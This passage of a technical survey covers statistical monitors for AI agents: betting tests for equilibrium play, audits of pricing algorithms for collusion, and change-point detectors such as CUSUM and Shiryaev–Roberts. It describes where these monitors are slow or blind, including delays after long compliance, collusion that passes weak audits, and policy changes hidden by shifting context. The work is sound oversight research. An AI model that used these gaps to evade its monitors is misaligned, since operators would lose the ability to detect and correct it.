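| **Player 1 chooses 1** | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. Both players can always choose 0, both can always choose 1, or they can randomise, with player 1 choosing 0 with probability 5/7 and player 2 with probability 5/11. The monitor does not need the intended equilibrium as an input.

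In one experiment, player 1 chooses 0 with probability 0.8 and player 2 does so with probability 10/11. Against this opponent, player 1 would do better to choose 0 every time. For that alternative, $X_t$ has three possible values:

- It is 0 with probability 0.8, when player 1 already chooses 0.
- It is −0.6 with probability 2/11, when player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 0, because player 1 receives 0.3 instead of 0.9.
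- It is 0.5 with probability 0.2/11, when both choose 1, because player 1 receives 0.7 instead of 0.2.

The average is −0.1, so the margin is 0.1. With a bet of 0.1, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

$$\frac{2}{11}\ln 1.06 + \frac{0.2}{11}\ln 0.95 = 0.00966$$

per round. The logarithm of the threshold, 80, is 4.382, so the evidence takes about 4.382/0.00966 = 454 rounds to reach it. The next table repeats this calculation for other bets and compares the game with the worst case for the same margin.

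| Size of bet | Rounds to reach 80 in this game | Rounds in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 892 | 1,168 |
| 0.1 | 454 | 875 |
| 0.4 | 125 | Evidence shrinks |
| 1 | 60 | One loss reduces the evidence to zero |

The calculation agrees well with the simulations. For a version of the game with a margin of 0.05 and a bet of 0.1, it predicts detection after about 907 rounds, and Gauthier and colleagues report an average of 911. They also found that detection became faster with every increase in the bet from 0.05 to 0.4. In this game player 1 gives up a gain far more often than it avoids a loss, and in most rounds the gambler risks nothing. The ideal bet would be 1.67, above the permitted maximum of 1.

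### Mixing over bets

An operator rarely knows the margin or the distribution of $X_t$ in advance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore divide the gambler's initial stake among many bet sizes, just as a likelihood-ratio monitor can divide it among several alternative policies. With a uniform mixture, the total evidence is the average of the evidence processes for all bet sizes $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The small bets preserve part of the stake when the game is risky, and the large bets soon make up most of the total if the game is favourable.

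Their Theorem 2.7 limits the average delay of the uniform mixture for a threshold $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \le \frac{12\left(\ln b + \ln(4/\eta) + \ln(3/2)\right)}{\eta^2}$$

With a threshold of 80 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is about 10,200 rounds, more than 20 times the 454 rounds calculated for a fixed bet of 0.1. But the same kind of growth calculation suggests that in this game the mixture itself would reach the threshold in roughly 80 rounds, because it places part of the stake on large bets.

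The bound is so much higher partly because it must cover every distribution of $X_t$ with the same margin. In the table, the worst of these raises the delay for a bet of 0.1 from 454 rounds to 875. Simplifications in the proof account for more of the gap. The proof uses a growth rate of $\eta^2/12$, or 0.00083 per round, only a sixth of what the best bet achieves in the worst case. It also counts only the bets between $\eta/4$ and $\eta/2$, which hold 2.5% of the initial stake, and this nearly doubles the growth required. Even when the operator knows the margin and sets the bet to match it, the paper's general bound is about 4,000 rounds. An operator can use these bounds to see how the delay depends on the margin and the threshold, but should simulate the actual game to estimate how long detection will take.

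The delay bound requires a positive margin because an arbitrarily small gain can take arbitrarily long to detect. Suppose an agent receives 0.5 in every round and would receive 0.5 + $\eta$ from the alternative. The payoffs involve no randomness, so the gambler can safely bet everything. The evidence then reaches 80 after 46 rounds if the margin $\eta$ is 0.1, but takes 4,385 rounds if it is 0.001. The limit on false alarms does not depend on the margin.

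Many operators would not want an alarm about a missed gain of 0.001. They can instead test for an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$. The monitor adds $\varepsilon$ to every $X_t$, so the evidence tends to grow only if the missed gain exceeds the tolerance. The monitor must also keep the bet at or below $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ so that the e-value cannot become negative.

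### False alarms in the simulations

Gauthier and colleagues also simulated the game with both players following the randomised equilibrium. They ran 300 trials for each combination of bet and permitted false-alarm rate, and counted the trials in which any of the four processes crossed the threshold.

| Size of bet | Limit of 20% (threshold 20) | Limit of 10% (threshold 40) | Limit of 5% (threshold 80) |
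|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.15 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 15.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |

The 1.0% figure comes from 300 trials of 4,000 rounds each, three of which produced a false alarm. The rate was low because small bets rarely reach the threshold by chance. Larger bets use more of the permitted error, which is one reason they detect departures sooner.

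The randomised equilibrium is a demanding case for this test because every $X_t$ has mean zero. If both players always chose action 0, $X_t$ would never be negative and the test could not raise a false alarm.

### What the guarantee assumes about play

The published proof assumes that the agents' joint actions in each round are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The argument also works under the slightly weaker condition that the expected value of $X_t$, given everything that happened before, is never negative. Agents that switch from one equilibrium to another between rounds therefore cause no extra false alarms.

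The guarantee can fail if the agents are in equilibrium only on average over a long period. Suppose $X_t$ is −0.5 for 100 rounds and then 0.5 for the next 100. The average is zero, but with a bet of 0.1 the evidence rises to about 131 by round 100 and triggers an alarm. Learning agents can produce such stretches. Gauthier and colleagues note that when all agents use no-regret learning, in which the gain an agent could have made in hindsight shrinks towards zero, their overall frequencies of play approach an equilibrium. The agents need not play an equilibrium in every round.

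The test also evaluates each round separately, but agents that meet repeatedly may have good reason to give up an immediate gain. Two sellers might both keep their prices high because each expects the other to respond to a price cut with one of its own. Either seller could earn more today by undercutting the other, so the evidence grows and the monitor raises an alarm, even though neither seller wants to change its strategy. An operator who wanted the agents to cooperate would consider this a false alarm, but a competition regulator might be looking for this behaviour.

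### Fixed records and correlated equilibria

The fixed-length test of Babichenko and colleagues also assumes independent rounds. For two agents with two actions each, it needs 74,000 rounds to be likely to give the right answer, whether or not there is a departure. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10,200 rounds above, which limit only the sequential test's average time until an alarm. Both figures grow with the logarithm of the number of actions and with $1/\eta^2$.

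Babichenko and colleagues state that the observer in their earlier test cannot see the players' strategies and works from their actions, although Gauthier and colleagues write that the test also requires knowledge of the joint strategy. Both tests therefore need the actions and the payoffs. The advantage of Gauthier and colleagues' newer test is that the monitor can check it after every round.

The payoff test also works for equilibria in which the agents' actions depend on one another. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent would gain by always taking one fixed action instead of following the arrangement. The test already makes this comparison, so it needs no change. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, because no agent may gain by switching to another action whenever it receives a particular recommendation. The monitor then runs a separate bet for each pair of recommended and replacement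 actions, and bets only in rounds with that recommendation. The two conditions are identical when each agent has two actions, but they can differ when there are three or more.

According to Gauthier and colleagues, the delay for correlated equilibria also grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. Babichenko and colleagues, however, prove that the number of observations needed to test for approximate correlated equilibrium grows at least with the square root of the number of actions. Both results can hold because they concern different departures. The fast test checks for a gain of $\eta$ from replacing one recommendation. Testing is slow when the total gain is spread over many recommendations, each of which rarely occurs.

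If the recommendations come from a known distribution, agents can check them without revealing their payoffs. In *Learning When to Take Advice*, Hines and Larson (2012) consider a mediator that announces the probability of each combination of actions and then privately recommends an action to each agent. Each agent first uses its own payoffs to check that following the advice is worthwhile, then tests whether the observed combinations match the announced probabilities.

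In one example, the agents accept a 10% chance of error and watch for 2,100 rounds. When everyone follows the advice, the test statistic is 4.7, below the cut-off of 6.25. When one agent finds the advice unprofitable and chooses at random instead, the statistic is 5,953. Because the test has a fixed length, it would not detect an agent that stopped following the advice after round 2,100.

### Estimating payoffs from recorded prices

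All these tests need payoffs for actions that the agents did not take. These payoffs are easy to look up in a small game, but real records usually contain only what happened. A shop that charges £10 has to guess how many customers would have bought at £9. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their test may require a model of the environment to supply such payoffs.

Errors in the model can cause false alarms. If the model overstates each counterfactual payoff by 0.02, agents that play the randomised equilibrium exactly will seem to be forgoing a gain of 0.02, and a mixture of bets will eventually trigger an alarm. An operator who knows the largest possible error can add it to the tolerance $\varepsilon$, but the monitor will then fail to detect real gains of that size.

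Research on pricing algorithms offers a way to estimate the missing payoffs without such a model. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose an audit that checks whether a seller's algorithm responds competitively to its market. Regulators worry that such algorithms may learn to keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement between sellers.

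In the model, a seller chooses from a fixed list of prices in each round. If its cost per item is $c$ and the demand at price $p$ is $x_t(p)$, a number between 0 and 1, its payoff is

$$u_t(p) = (p - c)\,x_t(p)$$

The audit requires the algorithm to choose its prices at random and to record the probability $\pi_t(p)$ of each one. If the seller posts price $p$, the auditor estimates the demand at that price as $x_t(p)/\pi_t(p)$ and the demand at every other price in that round as zero.

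These estimates can be far off in a single round but are correct on average. Suppose demand is 0.3 at a price that the algorithm posts 5% of the time. The estimate is 6 when the algorithm posts that price, about one round in 20, and 0 in the other rounds, which averages 0.3. The method works regardless of how other sellers choose their prices, but the estimates are very noisy for prices that the seller rarely posts.

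### Why one fixed price is too weak a comparison

The auditor uses the estimated demand to calculate the seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned in hindsight. Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. If $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged, the calibrated regret over $T$ rounds is

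$$R = \max_\sigma \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_t}\left[u_t(\sigma(p)) - u_t(p)\right]$$

Calibrated regret uses the same comparison as a correlated equilibrium. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, their joint prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round pricing game. Hartline and colleagues treat higher prices that depend on the threat of retaliation as collusion.

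Best-in-hindsight regret, a weaker measure, compares the seller's earnings with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. It corresponds to a coarse correlated equilibrium, and a colluding seller can keep it at zero.

Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.3 and everyone else 0.66.

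Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would earn 0.177, so its best-in-hindsight regret is not positive. But it would earn about 0.013 more per buyer if it kept the 0.3 price and charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66. Calibrated regret includes this missed gain, and so shows that seller 1 is not really competing for the buyers with higher valuations.

This example depends on seller 1's private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the weaker measure can fail even when neither seller has private information. They consider a common family of learning algorithms that almost never choose a price whose total past earnings are clearly lower than another's. They construct a market in which a competitor can lead such an algorithm to charge high prices in a substantial share of the rounds. Both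 sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, even though each seller's best-in-hindsight regret approaches zero.

Other researchers have shown that a competitor can also manipulate a seller whose calibrated regret approaches zero. The manipulator's calibrated regret then stays high, because the two sellers cannot both have low calibrated regret while prices remain above the competitive level. A regulator therefore has to audit every seller in the market.

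### Prices the seller never posts

The 2024 audit works only if the algorithm gives every price a positive probability in every round. A seller can modify its algorithm to sometimes choose a price completely at random, but with ten prices and a minimum probability of 1% each, these random choices take up a tenth of all rounds. Some sellers may also have ordinary reasons to avoid certain prices, such as a preference for £2.99 over £3.00.

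The 2025 audit removes this requirement by using a pessimistic estimate of regret, the highest value consistent with the data. It assumes only that demand does not rise when the price does. Demand at an unposted price can then be no higher than demand at the next lower price the seller might have posted in that round. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes everyone would have bought.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.1 faces a demand of 0.4 at a price of 0.50 and 0.3 at 0.60, and never tries 0.55. At 0.60 it earns 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The auditor assumes a demand of 0.4 at 0.55, which would earn 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, so the estimated gain from replacing 0.60 with 0.55 is 0.03. If the true demand at 0.55 is 0.35, the real gain is only 0.0075. The seller can reduce the estimate by occasionally trying 0.55.

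A competitive seller can therefore fail the audit because it has collected too little data. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they place the burden of proof on the seller. They show that any audit that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret must be at least this strict.

The formal guarantee requires a lot of data. With ten prices up to a maximum of 1, a minimum probability of 2% for each, a target regret of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 43 billion rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the audit suits online markets with very frequent transactions. They leave a more efficient test as an open problem.

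### When the auditor does not know the seller's cost

An outside auditor usually does not know what an item costs the seller. The audit therefore considers a range of possible costs and uses the one that makes the seller's regret lowest. This protects honest sellers, but it can also let colluding sellers pass, because a high price looks reasonable if the cost is high.

Hartline and colleagues tested this with two sellers that used Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method. The true costs were again 0.1 and 0.2, and the algorithms could choose prices from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In 100 simulations of a million rounds each, the sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The most profitable correlated equilibrium has prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

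Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the regulator set the limit at 0.006 and considered 0.3 a possible cost, it would not flag the seller. More data would not solve this problem, because the pattern was similar when the researchers calculated regret from the true demand.

The comparison also leaves out the safety margin that the formal audit adds to the estimate. These algorithms chose a random price only 1% of the time, so most prices had a probability of about 0.0005 in each round. The margin under the audit's formula would be about 150 after a million rounds, although no payoff can exceed 1, so the formal audit would fail every seller with such a record, whether or not the seller colluded.

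Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate the market to narrow the range of plausible costs. They also suggest requiring third-party pricing software to log the cost each seller enters. The log would help when an algorithm learns to collude even though the seller entered its true cost, as in the simulation, but not when the seller deliberately entered a false one.

### Regulation and learning in 2026

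*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes that regulators require pricing algorithms to achieve vanishing calibrated regret, and check this from market data without access to the source code. It also mentions the option of auditing best-in-hindsight regret, but the 2025 manipulation result is a strong reason to prefer calibrated regret, which is the stricter measure.

Some lawmakers have instead chosen to restrict the exchange of information between pricing algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that federal proposals and recent laws in California and New York go too far in this direction. Even algorithms that observe only their own payoffs can develop correlated behaviour as they respond to the market, and each algorithm's choices then carry useful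 information about what the others are doing.

The paper studies correlated equilibria in which this information has no value, so each player could do equally well with one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium has this property. A computer can find such an equilibrium efficiently when given a full description of the game. But the paper proves that a broad class of learning algorithms cannot reliably reach one through repeated play, even when one player's calibrated regret approaches zero. The class covers algorithms that move gradually away from a slightly worse action, which excludes methods like Foster and Young's that test a hypothesis and then change strategy abruptly.

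Hartline and colleagues conclude that a ban on all valuable implicit information would also prohibit algorithms that compete properly. The result also affects the choice of null hypothesis. If an operator requires learning agents to play a Nash equilibrium, their algorithms may not be able to guarantee it, whereas agents with vanishing calibrated regret can reach a correlated equilibrium.

### Why the pricing audit is not an online alarm

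The pricing audit examines the seller's log once it covers a fixed number of rounds. Repeating the audit every month would increase the overall chance of an error. Hartline and colleagues (2024) ask whether auditing could continue without a fixed end, but leave the question open.

The audit and the betting test also have opposite defaults when data are scarce. The betting test raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence of a departure, so an agent that produces little data is unlikely to trigger one. An auditor fails a seller until the data show that its regret is low, so a seller with too little data fails. The audit suits a regulator who can demand proof of compliance, while the betting test suits an operator who does not want to stop a working system without good reason.

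The two methods could be combined when the seller's cost is known. The auditor's estimate of a counterfactual payoff is correct on average, so a monitor can use it to calculate $X_t$. The estimated payoff is never negative for any alternative price above cost, so $X_t$ still cannot exceed 1 and $1 - \lambda X_t$ is still a valid e-value. Rarely posted prices would cause occasional large jumps in the evidence, but the limit on false alarms would hold.

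Choosing a suitable null hypothesis is harder. A pricing algorithm makes mistakes while it learns, so it misses gains in the early rounds even if its regret later approaches zero. If the null hypothesis is equilibrium play from the first round, the monitor could correctly detect these missed gains and raise an alarm even though the algorithm is learning as intended. The operator would have to allow a larger tolerance at first or start monitoring only after the algorithm has settled down.

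## How quickly can a change that begins during deployment be caught?

The tests described so far are slow to detect a departure that begins after a long period of good behaviour, such as one caused by a software update.

### Why good behaviour delays a later alarm

In the order-placement example, the policy calls for 10% aggressive orders and the monitor tests for 20%. While the agent complies, the logarithm of the evidence changes on average by

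$$0.9 \ln 0.889 + 0.1 \ln 2 = -0.0367$$

per decision. After 1,000 compliant decisions it has fallen by about 36.7, so a gambler who started with 1 has about $10^{-16}$ left. If the agent now switches to 20% aggressive orders, the logarithm rises by 0.0444 per decision. It has to recover the lost 36.7 and then gain another 4.6 to reach the threshold of 100, which takes about 41.3/0.0444 = 930 decisions. The same change at the start would have taken about 104.

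The detection delay has no upper limit. Each compliant decision before the change adds about 0.83 decisions to the delay, so a change that begins after a million compliant decisions would take roughly 826,000 more decisions to detect.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Page's method of 1954, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), solves this by restarting the test whenever the evidence falls below its starting level of 1. If $e_t$ is the e-value for decision $t$, the CUSUM evidence is

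$$C_t = e_t \times \max(C_{t-1}, 1), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts method, which dates from the 1960s, starts a new test at every decision and adds up the evidence from all of them. This sounds laborious, but every running test multiplies its evidence by the same new e-value, so the monitor needs to store only the total:

$$R_t = e_t \times (R_{t-1} + 1), \qquad R_0 = 0$$

The table follows both methods and the original single test through six orders.

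| Order | Single test | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Passive | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.68 |
| Aggressive | 1.58 | 2.00 | 5.36 |
| Aggressive | 3.16 | 4.00 | 12.72 |
| Passive | 2.81 | 3.56 | 12.19 |
| Aggressive | 5.62 | 7.11 | 26.38 |

From the moment of the change, both methods have at least as much evidence as a test started then, so the earlier delay bound applies however long the agent has complied. With a threshold of 10,000, the average delay is at most (9.210 + 0.693)/0.0444 = 223 decisions. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that CUSUM is slowest when its evidence is at the restart level as the change arrives. Any evidence left over from before the change can only make the alarm come sooner.

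### What the operator gives up

A single test with a threshold of 10,000 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM with the same threshold will eventually raise one, because it resets the accumulated evidence to its starting level whenever it falls below that level. The operator can still limit how often false alarms happen. The usual measure is the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed.

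For both methods, the average run length is at least as large as the threshold. In the Shiryaev–Roberts method, a new gambler with a stake of 1 joins at each decision. All the bets are fair, so after $t$ compliant decisions the gamblers' total wealth averages $t$. When the alarm is raised, their average wealth still equals the average number of decisions so far. The alarm requires their wealth to reach the threshold of 10,000, so the average run length is at least 10,000. CUSUM evidence never exceeds Shiryaev–Roberts evidence, so CUSUM cannot raise its alarm sooner.

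This guarantee is exact, but for CUSUM it is very loose. Wang and Xie's approximation puts the average run length in the example at about 370,000 decisions. The Shiryaev–Roberts figure is between 10,000 and about 20,000, because the order that triggers the alarm can at most roughly double the evidence. An operator who knows the intended policy exactly can therefore lower the CUSUM threshold to 300 and still keep the average run length above 10,000. The average delay is then at most about 144 decisions instead of 223.

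An average run length can also hide early false alarms. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a detector that ignores the data and raises its alarm at either the first or the seventh observation, with equal probability. Its average run length is 4, but half the time it gives a false alarm immediately. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts avoid this problem because, with a threshold of $b$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ decisions is at most $t/b$.

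Some operators may want to accept more early false alarms to catch immediate changes sooner, for instance just after releasing new software. Ramdas compares two detectors for a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed measurements. Both average 100 measurements before a false alarm. The first has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first measurement and is stricter afterwards, while the second is equally strict throughout. The first detector catches 39% of immediate changes at the first measurement, compared with 9% for the second, but its worst-case average delay is 11.5 measurements instead of 10.8.

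It is also possible to keep a limit on ever raising a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, note that the tests started at different times can have unequal initial stakes that add up to no more than 1. Later tests then start with less money, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, suggest a stake for the test that starts at decision $s$ of

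$$\pi_s = \frac{c}{s\,(1 + \ln s)^2}$$

where $c$, about 0.59, makes the stakes add up to 1. With a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm, the average delay in the order example is at most about 380 decisions for a change after 1,000 decisions, and 564 for a change after a million. This is far better than the single test, and some operators may prefer it to CUSUM if a false alarm would be very costly.

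### From decisions to clock time

A monitor with an average run length of 10,000 decisions could give a false alarm several times a minute if the agent makes 1,000 decisions a second, because the agent gets through 10,000 in ten seconds. For an agent that makes one decision a minute, the same run length is about a week.

Suppose the operator will accept one false alarm a month on average. At 1,000 decisions a second, a 30-day month of continuous operation contains about 2.6 billion decisions, so the operator sets the threshold to that number. This is about 259,000 times the earlier threshold, but the delay bound rises only from 223 decisions to 504, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the threshold. The next table gives the delay for three decision rates.

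| Decision rate | Decisions in 30 days | Average delay at most | In clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a second | 2.6 billion | 504 decisions | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 a second | 2.6 million | 348 decisions | 5.8 minutes |
| 1 a minute | 43,200 | 256 decisions | 4.3 hours |

The monitor needs its strictest threshold for the fast agent, yet it catches that agent soonest because evidence arrives so quickly. In the half-second before detection, the agent places about 50 aggressive orders beyond the number its intended policy would place.

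The size of the change affects detection delay much more than the strictness of the threshold does. If the fast agent's share of aggressive orders rises only from 10% to 11%, and the monitor tests for exactly that change, the delay bound increases from half a second to about 40 seconds. The same change would take about two weeks to detect in the agent that makes one decision a minute.

A guaranteed average run length of at least a month limits the chance of a false alarm on the first day to 1 in 30. But if the true average is close to a month, a false alarm is more likely than not by the end of the month.

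### E-detectors

The classical theory of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. Shin and colleagues found that the run-length guarantee needs much less. They define an e-detector as a nonnegative process $M_t$, starting at 0, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every rule $\tau$ for deciding when to stop, under every behaviour that the operator counts as normal. An e-process has a fixed budget of 1, while an e-detector's budget grows by 1 with each observation. If the monitor raises its alarm when $M_t$ reaches $b$, the average run length is at least $b$, by the same argument as for Shiryaev–Roberts.

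Normal behaviour can now be described by a class of distributions instead of a single known one. The observations may depend on one another and follow a different distribution each time, as long as they stay within the class. The run-length guarantee also holds regardless of when the change comes or what happens afterwards. Bounds on the delay do need such assumptions, and Shin and colleagues' bounds require behaviour after the change to be statistically stable and independent of what came before.

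They illustrate the method with the points by which the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, won or lost each game from 2010 to 2018. These margins vary from season to season in ways that are hard to model, so the researchers assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points and that a weak team's average margin is −1 or lower. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), the detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team in 2014.

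The payoff test for equilibrium also fits this framework. With that test's e-value, $1 - \lambda X_t$, the monitor can calculate

$$M_t = (1 - \lambda X_t)(M_{t-1} + 1)$$

for each agent and alternative. An average of e-detectors is again an e-detector, so the monitor can average the four processes in the two-player game and compare the result with a single threshold. Suppose the players have been in equilibrium for any length of time and then move to the departure examined earlier, in which player 1 could gain 0.1 per round. With a threshold of 10,000 and a bet of 0.4, the average delay is at most about 308 rounds.

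Like the mixtures described earlier, an average of several detectors can cover several possible departures. In the order example, averaging five detectors that each assume a different share of aggressive orders, one of them the correct share, raises the delay bound from 223 decisions to 259. Shin and colleagues warn against using the highest value instead of the average, because the result is generally not a valid e-detector.

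### How short can the delay be?

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, looked for rules that react to a change as fast as possible for a given rate of false alarms. Lorden used a strict standard, the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible history. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, later proposed a milder standard that averages the delay over all histories in which no alarm has yet occurred.

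By either standard, no detector with an average run length of at least $\gamma$ can have a worst-case delay much below

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

when $\gamma$ is very large. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old, 0.0444 in the order example. CUSUM reaches this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result, that CUSUM has the shortest possible delay by Lorden's standard at any run length, provided that the observations are independent and both distributions are known.

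The formula is asymptotic, so it is not a strict minimum for the delay. For a run length of 10,000, it gives a delay of 207 decisions, but CUSUM with a threshold of 300 has a run length above 10,000 and an average delay of at most 144 decisions. The gap between the formula and the true minimum stays roughly constant as the run length grows, so it matters less when the run length is very long.

Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, gives a lower bound that holds at any scale. It applies to detectors whose chance of a false alarm in the first $n$ decisions is at most $n/\gamma$. If $\mu$ is such a detector's average delay for a change at the first decision, then in the order example

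$$\mathrm{KL} \times \mu + \ln \mu + 1 \ge \ln \gamma$$

For $\gamma$ = 10,000, this means that $\mu$ is at least about 85 decisions. The shortest possible delay is therefore between about 85 and 144 decisions, and no improvement in the statistics could reduce it to 20.

The condition on early false alarms rules out detectors that seem fast only because they often raise alarms before any change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) explains that a limit on the average run length alone would admit such detectors.

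The delay also depends on how wide a range of behaviour the operator permits. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) extends the classical bound to cases where normal behaviour is a class of distributions. The divergence in the formula is then the distance from the new behaviour to the nearest permitted one, even if the agent never behaved that way. For example, an operator might permit any share of aggressive orders up to 15%, and an agent that has always placed 10% might move to 20%. The divergence is then measured between 20% and 15%, which gives 0.0090 and a delay of about 1,020 decisions, roughly five times the 207 needed when it is measured from 10%.

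### When the monitor does not know the old behaviour

Sometimes the operator cannot state a policy or a permitted range, and only wants to know whether the agent's behaviour has changed. Saha and Ramdas, who studied this problem in July 2026, call it non-partitioned because the operator does not divide possible behaviours into normal and abnormal. An agent that places 20% of its orders aggressively is fine if it has always done so, but not if the share used to be 10%.

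Their detector calculates Shiryaev–Roberts evidence against every possible constant behaviour, such as every share of aggressive orders from 0% to 100%, and uses the lowest value. An alarm therefore means that no single constant share explains the record well. The detector has exact guarantees that the average run length is at least the threshold and that the chance of an early false alarm has the same limit as before.

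The results on delay are asymptotic and require a long enough record from before the change. Under those conditions, the detector's delay matches, to a first approximation, the classical formula for a detector that knows the behaviour before and after the change. In 4,000 simulations by Saha and Ramdas, the average of normally distributed measurements shifted by one standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 1,000, the detector's average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method based on repeated confidence intervals and 13.8 from the classical formula.

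This flexibility requires more computation. CUSUM stores one number and updates it with one multiplication, while the exact version of the new detector checks every possible starting time again at each observation, so the work per decision grows with the length of the record. At 1,000 decisions a second, this would soon be a problem.

A change that comes very early may also be impossible to detect. Saha and Ramdas prove that if a detector limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$, and the change comes after $T$ observations, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most

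$$\frac{T \times \mathrm{KL}' + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}'$ is the divergence of the old behaviour from the new. For a change from 10% to 20% aggressive orders, this divergence is 0.0367. If the agent changes after 20 decisions and the limit on false alarms is 1%, the monitor has at most a 31% chance of ever detecting the change, even if it watches for years. Twenty orders are too few to establish that the agent used to behave differently. If the operator can state the intended policy, this limit does not apply, because the monitor no longer has to learn what is normal from those 20 orders.

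## What counts as normal when agents learn and conditions change?

A monitor's description of normal behaviour can go out of date while the agent is still doing what its operator wants. An agent may act differently because it is following the same policy in new conditions, because it has learned something useful with its operator's approval, or because its policy has changed in a way that nobody approved. Only the third is a departure from the intended strategy, but a monitor can easily flag the first two as departures as well.

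### Why counting actions is not enough

For example, the trading agent should place 10% of its orders aggressively in a calm market and 40% in a volatile one. It makes 80% of its decisions in calm markets, so 16% of its orders are aggressive overall. One month, this figure rises to 28%. The table shows two possible explanations.

| | Decisions in calm markets | Aggressive orders when calm | Aggressive orders when volatile | Aggressive orders overall |
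|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 80% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| **More volatile market, same policy** | 40% | 10% | 40% | 28% |
| **Same market, different policy** | 80% | 25% | 40% | 28% |

Counting aggressive orders is not enough to distinguish a change in the policy from a change in the market, because either can change the count. A monitor can separate the two by comparing each order with the policy's probability for it in the current market, since the share of aggressive orders within each type of market stays the same unless the policy changes.

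This works only if the monitor records everything the policy depends on. Suppose the agent also trades more aggressively near a client's deadline. In calm markets it places 5% of its orders aggressively when it has plenty of time and 55% in the last few minutes. If a tenth of its calm-market decisions come near a deadline, the average is 10%. If clients set shorter deadlines and that proportion rises to 40%, the average becomes 25%, although the policy hasn't changed. A monitor that records volatility but not deadlines would record the same figures as in the table's last row. If it tested for a 25% share of aggressive orders, it would raise a false alarm after about 50 calm-market decisions on average.

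A monitor cannot distinguish approved learning from an unwanted change using only a record of states and actions, even a complete one. A trading agent may place more aggressive orders because it has learned that its passive orders often go unfilled, or because of a programming error, and the data could be identical in both cases. The monitor needs other information, such as a list of approved changes or a measure of harm.

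Many tests also take a fixed policy as their null hypothesis, which becomes false as soon as the agent learns. Gauthier and colleagues call the assumption of stable behaviour unrealistic for learning agents, and analyse detection times only for departures that stay constant. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a similar problem with deployed language models. Users adapt to earlier answers and developers update the models, so a monitor can rarely treat successive interactions as interchangeable.

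### Control charts

When no stated policy is available, the monitor needs a baseline. Shewhart's control charts use the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of a set of reference readings to set the alarm limits at

$$\hat\mu \pm k\hat\sigma$$

where $k$ is usually 2 or 3. For example, if the agent's hourly share of aggressive orders has averaged 16% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the limits for $k = 3$ are 10% and 22%.

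If the readings are independent and normally distributed, about 0.27% of them fall outside these limits by chance, which gives about one false alarm every 370 hours. With $k = 2$, there is a false alarm about every 22 hours. These rates hold only if the reference period is long. With only ten reference readings, the rate for $k = 3$ rises to about 1.9%, because the mean and standard deviation are uncertain.

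The operator also has to choose which readings serve as the reference. A fixed baseline comes from one period and stays the same afterwards. A moving baseline uses the most recent readings, such as the last 200, so the limits change as the agent's behaviour changes.

### Five agents that learn from one another

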